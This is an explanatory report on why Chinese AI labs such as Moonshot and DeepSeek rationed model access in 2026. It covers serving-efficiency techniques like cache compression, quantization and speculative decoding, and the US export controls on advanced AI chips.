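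Charging for priority raises money, but it doesn't add capacity until the lab spends that money on chips. Moonshot has charged for priority since May 2024, when it offered faster responses at prices from 5.2 yuan for four days to 399 yuan for a year, according to The Star's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi Chatbot, China’s answer to ChatGPT, offers premium service* (2024). By March 2026, some corporate customers had committed or prepaid tens of millions of dollars to secure access, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Until the lab adds chips, serving these customers first makes everyone else wait longer.

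A lab can serve many more people with the same cluster by responding to each one more slowly, as SemiAnalysis's tests of K3 showed. Shen reported that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models. Moonshot may have been running large batches to serve more people, but the model's size or the type of chip could also explain the difference.

Prices that vary by the hour suit work that can wait. DeepSeek offered night-time discounts in early 2025, which a company could use to process a backlog of documents. Such discounts are much less useful to someone who needs an answer during a meeting.

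Users find it hardest to detect a switch to a weaker model or shorter reasoning. In October, Moonshot changed its settings to reduce sub-agents and shorten output. Users lose nothing if the extra work was useless, but if some of it improved the answers, the change saves chips by lowering quality, and few users could tell.

### Serving today's users or training the next model

A lab can also serve more people by taking chips away from research. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, half for serving and half for training its next model, and demand rises to 50 per cent above what it can serve. Moving 2,500 chips to serving would meet the demand but halve the number left for training, so a three-month training run would take six months. If the lab leaves the chips where they are, it has to turn away a third of the requests.

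Serving brings in immediate revenue, which the lab may need to rent more chips. However, models quickly lose their appeal. K3.1 Pro replaced K3 as Moonshot's best model after only three months, and a lab that falls behind may soon lose users and have spare chips. But Huxiu observes that a better model attracts more users, and serving them takes more chips just as the lab has to start work on the next model.

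DeepSeek used to avoid part of the conflict over machines by moving some from serving to research at night. This depends on demand falling at night, so a lab with customers in many time zones, or with agents that run overnight, may have fewer idle chips to move.

There are signs that the compute shortage is hurting research. Caixin reported in November that Chinese labs were updating their models more slowly amid the shortage and looking to other products for growth, including office suites and software that runs models as agents.

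### Letting other companies serve the model

An open-weight lab can also let other companies serve its model on their own chips. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, eight days after it stopped accepting subscribers. The company's president had already announced the release on 18 July, so the shortage didn't prompt the decision.

GMI Cloud's *Kimi K3 is coming to GMI on Day 0* (2026), posted on 24 July, advertises a monthly coding subscription that includes K3. Customers whom Moonshot had turned away could sign up for early access to a similar product from GMI before Moonshot had released the model's weights.

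Companies much larger than Moonshot already hosted an earlier Kimi model. Cloudflare announced on 12 June that it was hosting Kimi K2.7 Code (*Moonshot AI Kimi K2.7 Code now available on Workers AI*, 2026). GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, added the model to its coding assistant in July, first for individuals and then for companies. According to *Kimi K2.7 now available for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), GitHub runs the model on Microsoft's cloud, so this use takes up none of Moonshot's chips.

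But Moonshot may receive little or none of the revenue. As Willison noted, its 2025 licence for K2 required only that very large commercial users display the model's name, so a host on those terms owed Moonshot no fee. Hosts also don't have to recover the cost of training, so they can charge prices closer to the cost of serving. In its essay, Huxiu asks how the company that paid for the research can earn enough to develop its next model.

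The loss is smaller while the lab has no spare capacity. If Moonshot would have refused a request anyway, it loses nothing when another company answers it, and may gain a developer who gets used to Kimi. But once Moonshot has more chips, it has to win that customer back from a cheaper host. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that labs "still make money in a number of ways", since they can keep selling subscriptions and API access. Wide use also brings influence. For example, Fortune reported that the American company Cursor used Kimi to help build its own coding agent.

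Outside hosts help developers more than they help people who use the Kimi app. A developer can often switch hosts by changing a few settings. Using a model through a cloud takes some technical skill, so an ordinary user who can't get access to the app is more likely to try a different chatbot.

### Demand across China

Moonshot and DeepSeek ran short of capacity while AI use in China was growing very fast. On 23 October 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published *大模型词元服务性能监测报告（2026年）*, a report on the performance of Chinese model services. According to Huxiu, the report put China's consumption in June 2026 at about 500 trillion tokens a day, nearly four times the level of December 2025. At that pace, consumption would grow almost sixteenfold in a year.

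Processing 500 trillion tokens a day would take about 1.2 million H800s at the rate of DeepSeek's cluster in February 2025. The real number could be much lower, because newer chips are faster, small models need less computation per token, and agents take much of their input from the cache.

In the same report, the average price of model services, adjusted for different models and billing methods, rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. The increase is consistent with a shortage, but customers may also have moved from cheap models to better ones, which would raise the average even if no company changed its prices. At least one company, Moonshot, cut its API price in October.

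The consumption figure counts tokens that companies delivered, so Chinese providers served nearly four times as many tokens in June as they had six months earlier. They did so through some combination of more chips, better software, smaller models and fuller use of existing hardware, but Moonshot and DeepSeek still couldn't meet demand.

### Did export controls cause the shortages?

Shen connected Moonshot's pause to the US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Chan also said the controls had constrained Chinese labs' computing power, adding, "they talk about it all the time". Huxiu notes that the United States introduced the controls in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023, just as China's model start-ups were starting out. That year, OpenAI got billions of dollars and cloud access from Microsoft, and Anthropic made similar deals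 with Google and Amazon.

Omdia analyst Lian Jye Su thought poor forecasting was the more likely cause of the July pause, and Moonshot's statement that requests had far exceeded its forecast supports this view. Su also told AsiaOne that new models generally attract a rush of users that can strain a company's systems, and that K3 is "very demanding" to run.

A bad forecast doesn't explain Moonshot's earlier shortages, though, since the company could hardly have been surprised every time. The Huxiu essay describes a dinner in 2024 at which one of Moonshot's founders turned down corporate customers because the company lacked computing power. This is one person's memory of a private conversation, but it fits with the priority fees Moonshot introduced that year. In March 2026, months before K3, CnTechPost reported that limits on API use had quickly tightened after the release of K2.5.

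Rapid growth could produce the same pattern without export controls. A start-up whose traffic multiplies every year may run short at each launch because it can't afford to keep thousands of chips idle in case the next model is popular. American labs can buy the chips that Chinese companies can't, but they run short too. Anthropic, for example, bought expensive short-term computing capacity in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate that worldwide demand is growing about three times as fast as capacity suggests that labs would have had to ration some use in 2026 regardless of US policy.

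Export controls make more difference to how a lab can respond to a shortage. An American lab with enough money can outbid other customers for capacity at short notice, and the shortage then reduces its profits. Moonshot had plenty of cash in July, but it couldn't legally import Nvidia's best chips, and its other sources of supply were smaller or less certain. It could therefore buy less extra capacity, so more of the shortage fell on its users.

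DeepSeek's November limits are better evidence of a lasting shortage than Moonshot's pause. The company had warned of a shortage when it released V4, and expected Huawei's new chips to relieve it in the second half of the year. The limits suggest that either too few chips had arrived or demand had grown faster than deliveries. But DeepSeek's chat service was also free, which encourages heavier use. A modest subscription might have reduced the load or paid for more chips.

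If poor forecasting was the main cause, a lab should recover within weeks or a few months, once it has rented and set up more chips. Its shortages should also follow launches and fade between them. In a lasting chip shortage, a lab would keep turning away people willing to pay full price, even in ordinary weeks. It would also wait a long time for chips or pay much more for them than foreign companies do. Moonshot resumed sales by late October, then throttled its subscribers as soon as it released another popular model, which is consistent with either explanation.

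It is also unclear whether companies with their own clouds were rationing at the same time. If Alibaba and ByteDance had spare chips while Moonshot and DeepSeek turned people away, the problem would lie less in China's total supply than in how it is divided among companies. TechNode reported on 16 November, the day after DeepSeek's limits appeared, that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max with lower API prices. A company desperately short of chips would be unlikely to invite more traffic, although Alibaba may have made the model cheaper to run.

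The labs disclosed too little to settle the question. Moonshot didn't say in its July statement how many chips it had or was waiting for, or what it was paying for them. DeepSeek had announced nothing about its limits beyond the notices on users' screens.

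## Getting more output from the same chips

A lab that can't get more chips can still serve more people if each chip produces more tokens. Each of the main methods eases one of the limits described earlier (memory, memory speed, arithmetic or the network between chips) but often makes another worse.

### Smaller caches

The KV cache fills most of the memory that the weights leave free, so a smaller cache makes room for more conversations. Attention in each layer is split into dozens of parallel heads, and each head originally stored its own keys and values. In 2019, Google's Noam Shazeer proposed that the heads share one set. In 2024, DeepSeek introduced a different method, which compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the cache of DeepSeek's V3 at 70 kilobytes per token, compared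 with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even though Llama is the smaller model.

The V4 models also merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers merge every four tokens into one entry, then quickly score the entries and pick the 512 or 1,024 most relevant to the new token. The chips skip the rest, so engineers call this sparse attention. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read every entry. Both kinds of layer keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much cache. Short chats benefit much less, because attention accounts for little of their computation.

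DeepSeek went further in September with V4.1-Flash. Only four of its 40 layers store their own long-range cache entries, in 4-bit form, and the other layers reuse them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache of 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4-Flash's. A 100,000-token conversation therefore takes about 89 megabytes plus a small fixed amount, compared with 7 gigabytes for V3. Most of the prompt also passes through only the first half of the layers, which nearly halves the arithmetic in prefill.

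Compression loses information, although DeepSeek found only marginal losses in its own tests. The developer also has to design and train the model for it. Operators can instead compress the caches of an existing model, but this takes extra computation. The method in *AnchorKV* (2026) reduces the cache to a nineteenth of its size but makes prefill take 12 to 30 per cent longer, so it is worthwhile only for operators that have run out of memory.

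### Fewer bits per number

Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves both the memory the weights take up and the bytes that chips read during decode. Going from 8 bits to 4 nearly halves them again. Kimi K3 uses 4-bit numbers for most of its weights, and V4 uses them for its experts. Such coarse rounding would normally damage a model, so both labs simulate it during the later stages of training, and the model adjusts.

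Storing weights in 4 bits doesn't necessarily make the arithmetic faster. V4 multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit intermediate results, and existing chips do this no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Prefill therefore gains much less than decode. Rounding some numbers also hurts accuracy, so DeepSeek kept the cache entries for the most recent tokens at 8 bits.

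### Separate chips for prefill and decode

When the same chips do both prefill and decode, one user's long prompt can delay other users' answers. Around 2024, several research groups proposed separating the two stages, and Moonshot AI built its Kimi service this way. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which runs prefill on one group of chips and sends the finished caches to another group for decode. It also pools the servers' ordinary memory and solid-state drives into one large shared cache. Under real workloads, the system let Kimi handle 75 per cent more requests. The paper's much higher figure, a 525 per cent increase in throughput, was the best result in certain simulations.

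The caches have to cross the network quickly, or the decode chips sit idle. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot and Tsinghua University, measured how fast an eight-chip server produces cache from 32,000-token prompts. The server produced 60 gigabits a second with MiniMax-M2.5, which has a conventional cache, and less than 5 with MiMo-V2-Flash, in which most layers attend only to recent tokens. The researchers also modelled a system that sends long prompts to a separate data centre whose chips have faster arithmetic. Its throughput was 54 per cent higher than that of a cluster with one type of chip, but only about 15 per cent higher at equal cost, so most of the gain came from spending more on hardware.

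Separation can also leave chips idle. Decode chips typically have spare arithmetic capacity, and *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) proposes giving them some prefill work when the prefill chips are busy. If all the chips are the same type, an operator can instead move some from one group to the other.

### Reusing input that the chips have already processed

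In February 2025, DeepSeek's cluster served 56 per cent of its input from a cache. Without the cache, prefill would have needed about 217 servers instead of 95, and the whole service about 350 instead of 227. These estimates assume that fetching cached tokens takes almost no server time.

The drawback of caching is the storage it requires. In DeepSeek's V4 service, uncompressed entries for recent tokens filled nearly half of the stored cache, although hardly anyone needed them after a few minutes. V4.1-Flash keeps these entries in ordinary memory for a few minutes and then deletes them. If the user returns later, the chips recompute an approximate version from the last 128 tokens. This change and the smaller long-range cache together cut storage to an eighth.

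DeepSeek guarantees to keep the long-range cache for at least 72 hours. After that, the chips might have to process the whole conversation again, which may explain the November notice that users could no longer continue long conversations after 72 hours of inactivity.

Kimi K3's fixed-size summaries make reuse harder, because the model overwrites them with every token. A server can return to an earlier point in a conversation only if it saved a copy of the summary at that point. vLLM had to redesign its caching to handle this.

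### Drafting several tokens at once

Speculative decoding makes use of the arithmetic units that sit idle during decode. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all of them in one pass. The server keeps the guesses up to the first one that the main model rejects, and adds one token from the main model. Two teams published the modern form of the method in 2023. Its acceptance rule preserves the probabilities of the main model's output, so users get the same quality. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, give the time it takes:

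*time per token = (drafting time + checking time) ÷ tokens accepted*

If a normal pass produces one token in 20 milliseconds, and a round of drafting and checking produces three tokens in 24 milliseconds, the time per token falls to 8 milliseconds.

On a busy server, every rejected guess takes up capacity another user could have used. DeepSeek found that always drafting three or five tokens reduced its total output under heavy load, so its earlier system drafted only one. DSpark estimates the chance that each guess will be accepted and checks fewer guesses as the load rises. In live traffic, it increased V4-Flash's total output by 51 per cent over the one-token system when each user got 80 tokens a second, and V4-Pro's by 52 per cent at 35 tokens a second. At 120 tokens a second, V4-Flash's gain was 661 per cent, but Cheng and colleagues discount this figure because the old system could serve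 very few users at that speed.

The benefit also depends on what people ask for. In tests, a small Qwen model accepted 77 per cent of the drafted tokens in mathematics but only 46 per cent in ordinary chat.

### Spreading experts over many chips

Spreading a model's experts over many chips gives each expert a larger batch, but the tokens must then travel between chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate that for V3, on a network of 400 gigabits a second, these transfers take about 0.24 milliseconds per layer, or 14.8 milliseconds for all 61 layers. That limits each user to 67 tokens a second even if everything else is ideal. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 closely linked chips, would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200 tokens a second.

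A lab with slower links can hide part of the delay. V4's software divides the experts into small groups, and while the chips compute one group, the network delivers the tokens for the next. DeepSeek measured speeds 1.5 to 1.73 times those of a well-tuned version without this overlap, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The remaining difficulty is that if many tokens need the same expert, the chip holding that expert falls behind and the others have to wait.

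### Why the gains don't simply multiply

Suppose a lab has eight B300s with 2,000 gigabytes free for weights and caches, and a combined memory speed of 64 terabytes a second. Its model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, 40 billion of them active. Each conversation has 100,000 tokens and a 7-gigabyte cache, as in V3. The lab then halves the bytes per parameter, cuts the cache to a quarter, or does both. If every step reads all the weights and caches, the ceilings for decode are:

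| Version | Weights | Cache per conversation | Conversations that fit | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 GB | 7 GB | 142 | 4,600 |
| Half the bytes per parameter | 500 GB | 7 GB | 214 | 6,900 |
| A quarter of the cache | 1,000 GB | 1.75 GB | 571 | 18,300 |
| Both | 500 GB | 1.75 GB | 857 | 27,400 |

Halving the weights and quartering the caches together raise output sixfold, not eightfold, because halving the weights frees only 500 gigabytes, which increases the space for caches by half. The sixfold gain requires enough users to fill the memory. If there are still only 142 conversations, total output rises about 2.7-fold, and each user gets about 85 tokens a second instead of 32.

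Quartering the cache again would make room for about 3,400 conversations. But if the chips sustain 5 quadrillion operations a second, as in the earlier prefill example, they can generate at most 62,500 tokens a second, so output would rise 2.3-fold instead of fourfold. With arithmetic now the bottleneck, speculative decoding would no longer help much, since it depends on spare arithmetic capacity.

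The table also leaves out prefill. In DeepSeek's cluster of February 2025, about 131 of the 227 servers did decode. A sixfold gain in decode would let 22 servers do that work, but prefill would still need 95, so the cluster could serve a little less than twice as many people.

Measurements show the same effect on a smaller scale. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) tested a 4-bit cache against an 8-bit one on an H200 with eight conversations of 16,000 tokens. The core attention calculation ran 1.92 times as fast, but the whole step only fell from 8.43 to 7.55 milliseconds because most of the other work took as long as before. Prefill became 2 to 5 per cent slower.

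Extra memory can occasionally raise a chip's output by a much larger proportion than the increase in memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, an H100 serving DeepSeek's R1 at 50 tokens a second per user processes 74 tokens a second in total, while an H200 processes 982. The H200 differs mainly in its memory, though SemiAnalysis also tested more serving programs on it, which may explain part of the gap.

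Large gains can also reflect a poor starting point. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) advertise a hundredfold improvement in 26 days. Software for a new design is usually slow on the first day, so a lab can't expect to repeat such a gain once it has tuned its system.

### Cheaper tokens can increase total use

If a lab halves the chip time per token, it could serve the same users with half the chips. But it will probably lower prices or relax quotas, and people will then use the model more, which economists call a rebound. If use more than doubles, the lab needs more chips than before.

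Agents make this quite likely. By the earlier estimate, an agent task takes as much server time as 150 chatbot exchanges. If everyone has ten exchanges a day and the lab halves the server time each exchange or task takes, about one user in 150 switching to ten agent tasks a day would use up all the savings.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* makes clear that DeepSeek intends its savings to widen the use of agents. DeepSeek also used part of the savings to make the model bigger, with 552 billion parameters in the main network compared with V4-Flash's 284 billion. About two months after its release, V4.1-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, in the same week that DeepSeek restricted its free service. This fits a rebound, but some users may have switched from other models, and a better model attracts users even if the price stays the same.

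Lower prices aren't the only reason demand has grown, though. China's token consumption nearly quadrupled in the six months to June 2026 even though average prices rose, so people evidently found more uses for tokens.

### Did scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

Some of the designs respond to a lack of good hardware. Zhao and colleagues describe fitting V3 to the limits of the H800, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. V4's overlapping scheme lets it tolerate slower links. Mooncake rejects some requests early when it predicts an overload, because Moonshot, unlike most researchers in the field, couldn't assume it could answer every request.

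However, many of the underlying ideas came from companies with plenty of chips. Google researchers proposed sharing keys and values between attention heads and helped introduce speculative decoding. Zhao and colleagues credit V3's method of predicting several tokens to Gloeckle and colleagues, a team at Meta. Rich companies also have reason to use chips efficiently, since they can use the chips they free to serve more paying customers.

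A small budget could have pushed a lab to save computing power even without export controls. Zhao and colleagues describe the cost of giant clusters as the obstacle for small teams, and name the French start-up Mistral alongside DeepSeek. Mistral could buy Nvidia's best chips, yet it too built mixture-of-experts models to save computing power. A shortage of chips may even slow the search for better designs, because labs need chips to test them.

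It is hard to tell whether Chinese labs are more efficient than American ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their best models' active parameters, cache sizes or output per chip. Prices are a poor substitute, since they include each company's profit or loss. The published evidence does show that Chinese labs have become much more efficient than they were, and that shortages influenced which savings they pursued.

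Any lead would also be hard to keep. DeepSeek has published V4's weights and much of the software that makes it fast, including the Nvidia version of its overlapping scheme, so American companies can use the same methods on more and better chips.

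## US export controls on advanced AI chips

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. For most of that time, it has reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", so sellers could expect a refusal. The rules also cover chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan, because those chips depend on American technology.

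BIS has changed its export rules on finished chips several times since 2022, restricting them by a different measure in each version. It controls chipmaking equipment under separate rules, which limit what Chinese factories can produce and would still matter if Nvidia could sell any chip to China.

### October 2022: arithmetic and link speed

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), restricted a chip only if it met two thresholds. The number of arithmetic operations it could do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers had to be at least 4,800, and its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Fast links matter most in training, when thousands of chips constantly exchange results.

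Nvidia therefore had to get below only one of the limits. It cut the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the H800, with the same arithmetic speed and the same memory. The slower links made it harder to divide a model among several chips, but for a model that fitted on one chip, the H800 was as good as an H100.

### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

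A year later, BIS dropped the link-speed test and kept the arithmetic limit, so the H800 now needed a licence too. It also added a limit on performance density, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes as a way to "preempt future workarounds". The full rule defines the two measures as follows:

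*total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions × bit length*

*performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres*

The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. TPP is therefore the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. If a chip handles several number formats, BIS uses the one with the highest result. The H100 does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832, more than three times the limit.

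Performance density closes a gap that TPP alone would leave open. Without it, a company could sell three small chips with a TPP of 1,600 each, and the buyer could combine them to get the power of one restricted chip. If each had an area of 200 square millimetres, its density would be 8, which is over the limit of 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 reaches that density at 811 square millimetres, almost exactly the size of an H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these thresholds for data-centre chips:

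| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which can still demand a licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which can still demand a licence |

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit just below these thresholds, so it needed neither a licence nor a notice. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, just under 2,400. Nvidia made it by disabling much of the H100's circuitry, but the disabled parts still count towards the area of 814 square millimetres, so the density is only 2.9, also below the threshold.

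| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory speed | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

### Why the H20 was good at writing answers

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but reads its memory 19 per cent faster. Neither TPP nor performance density includes memory, and decode speed usually depends on how fast the chip reads its memory.

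A single chip might serve 20 conversations at once with a model that has 40 billion one-byte parameters and uses all of them for every token. If each conversation has a one-gigabyte cache, the chip must read 60 gigabytes from memory at each step, which produces one token per conversation. This takes at least 17.9 milliseconds on an H100 and 15 on an H20, so they can generate at most about 1,120 and 1,330 tokens a second, respectively. The H20 needs about 5 milliseconds per step for the arithmetic at its rated speed for 8-bit numbers, so its weaker arithmetic doesn't limit its output here.

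Prefill, by contrast, depends mainly on arithmetic, which an H20 does much more slowly than an H100. To read a 10,000-token prompt with the same model, an H100 needs at least 0.4 seconds and an H20 needs at least 2.7 seconds. In DeepSeek's cluster of February 2025, each prefill chip did about 300 trillion operations a second, slightly more than an H20's theoretical maximum. Training also depends mainly on arithmetic. A run that took two months on H100s would take about 13 months on the same number of H20s if both ran at the same fraction of their rated speed.

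The H20 loses its advantage in decode when batches are large. By the earlier calculation, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 conversations per batch on an H20, compared with nearly 300 on an H100. An operator who wants the lowest cost per token would therefore prefer the H100, while the H20 suits fast answers to fewer users, or long conversations with large caches. A lab with both H800s and H20s could use the H800s for prefill and the H20s for decode.

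The first two rules thus limited training more than serving. Chip totals given in H100-equivalents understate how many users a stock of H20s can serve, because the unit measures arithmetic speed and counts an H20 as only 0.15 of an H100.

### December 2024 to August 2025: memory and the H20

In December 2024, BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory. The rule restricted separate sales of memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area, but exempted memory already mounted on a finished processor. Nvidia could therefore still sell H20s with 96 gigabytes of this memory, but Huawei could no longer buy it for its own chips. Epoch AI now considers the supply of this memory the main limit on Huawei's production.

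In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. This was the first time that a chip could be restricted for its memory bandwidth alone. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders that it could no longer use.

The ban lasted about three months. In July, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

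### The opening to the H200

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews export applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so it just qualifies. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

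*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the H20, which is roughly the ratio of their total processing performance (TPP), 6.7 to 1. However, the H200 has only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth and about 1.5 times the memory capacity. Allowing H200 sales to China therefore makes much more difference to training and prefill than to decode.

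The rule attaches conditions to each sale:

- The seller must show that the exports won't delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for them.
- China's share of a product can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States, measured in TPP. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s there, it could export up to 500,000.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States.
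- The buyer can't be a military user or give one remote access, and the seller must list any customers in China who will rent the chips over a network.

If the buyer is a cloud company, it and its customers also may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop a lab from publishing the weights of a model it trained on rented H200s. The lab could still use the same chips to serve a model it had trained elsewhere.

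The chips also have to be exported from the United States, since BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries. An H200 that TSMC makes in Taiwan has to be shipped to the United States for testing before it can go to China, which adds time and cost.

BIS's documents lead to the following position in early December 2026:

| Sale | How BIS treats it |
|---|---|
| Data-centre chips below the 2023 thresholds | No licence, unless BIS has told the seller otherwise, as it did for the H20 |
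| H200, MI325X and weaker controlled chips, from the United States to a buyer in China | Case by case, if the seller meets the conditions |
| B200, B300 and other chips above the 2026 limits | Presumption of denial |
| Any controlled chip for a Chinese-owned company in another country | Presumption of denial |

The licence requirement in the last row has applied since late 2023. BIS restated it on 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, after it stopped enforcing parts of a newer rule on worldwide chip sales. A separate US rule of November 2026 addresses renting chips in a foreign company's data centre.

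Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the rule in a statement issued with it, arguing that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Members of Congress objected. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) describes a hearing where lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that better chips could speed up its AI and military programmes.

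Another objection is that making chips for China could delay supplies to American customers. The think tank IFP calculates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for the US, because both chips use the same type of memory, with six stacks on an H200 and eight on a B200. Since a B200 has about 2.3 times the H200's TPP, America would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that memory makers can't increase their output at all. The rule forbids exports that cause such delays, but BIS has to rely largely on the seller's own evidence that an export won't cause them.

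### What has been approved and what has arrived

BIS had approved far more chips by May 2026 than Nvidia and AMD had delivered. On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released normally confidential licence records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The two companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The tables, dated 11 May, list the sales as "Approved, not shipped".

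Most of the approved buyers that EconoTimes lists are large internet companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 Nvidia chips, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 from AMD. Baidu could buy 43,000 from Nvidia. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek is on the list, so they would probably have to rent the chips from one of these companies.

On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. It is unclear how the companies could receive those chips, since BIS presumes denial of export licences for Chinese companies' data centres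 abroad.

Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in its third quarter. These were Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia was no longer shipping them. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) notes that the company also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter.

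At roughly $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. That is 44 times the average number DeepSeek used to serve its models in February 2025, but only about 9 per cent of the chips BIS had approved by May.

The gap makes it hard to blame the shortage entirely on Washington, at least in 2026. Beijing's import policy held back some of the chips. BIS did not obstruct these sales. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But the US government set the conditions and took a long time to decide, and no Chinese company could legally import a B200.

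### How the controls reduce serving capacity

The most direct effect of the controls is that Chinese companies have fewer chips. A lab with half as many chips of the same kind can serve about half as many users at the same speed.

The chips that Chinese companies can buy are also older, so each one produces fewer tokens, as SemiAnalysis's tests of the H200 and B300 showed. They have less memory too. Holding Kimi K3 takes at least 12 H200s, compared with six B300s, and that leaves little memory for conversations.

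Scarcity also raises prices. Smugglers charge for their risk, and the US government takes a share of licensed sales, a cost the seller may pass on to the buyer. A lab with $20,000 an hour to spend can rent 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, but only about 6,700 at $3. Higher prices hurt a start-up like Moonshot more than Alibaba, which can pay for chips with profits from its other businesses.

Uncertain supply may do as much harm as a stable ban. The H20 was legal until April 2025, blocked until that summer and then legal again. The H200 became legal in January 2026, but deliveries began in August and stopped by mid-November. A lab that plans a launch six months ahead can't tell which chips it will have and may have to prepare its software for several types. Uncertainty also encourages big companies to stockpile chips, which leaves fewer for independent labs to rent.

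### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of restricted chips into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative journalism documented nearly 300,000 of these. The range is wide because the estimate also allows for undetected smuggling.

The documented smuggled chips alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China had bought legally or made itself. This implies that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources, so the median estimate of smuggling would increase its total by more than half. Smuggling on that scale would have given China several times as much computing power as Nvidia's licensed sales in the third quarter of 2026.

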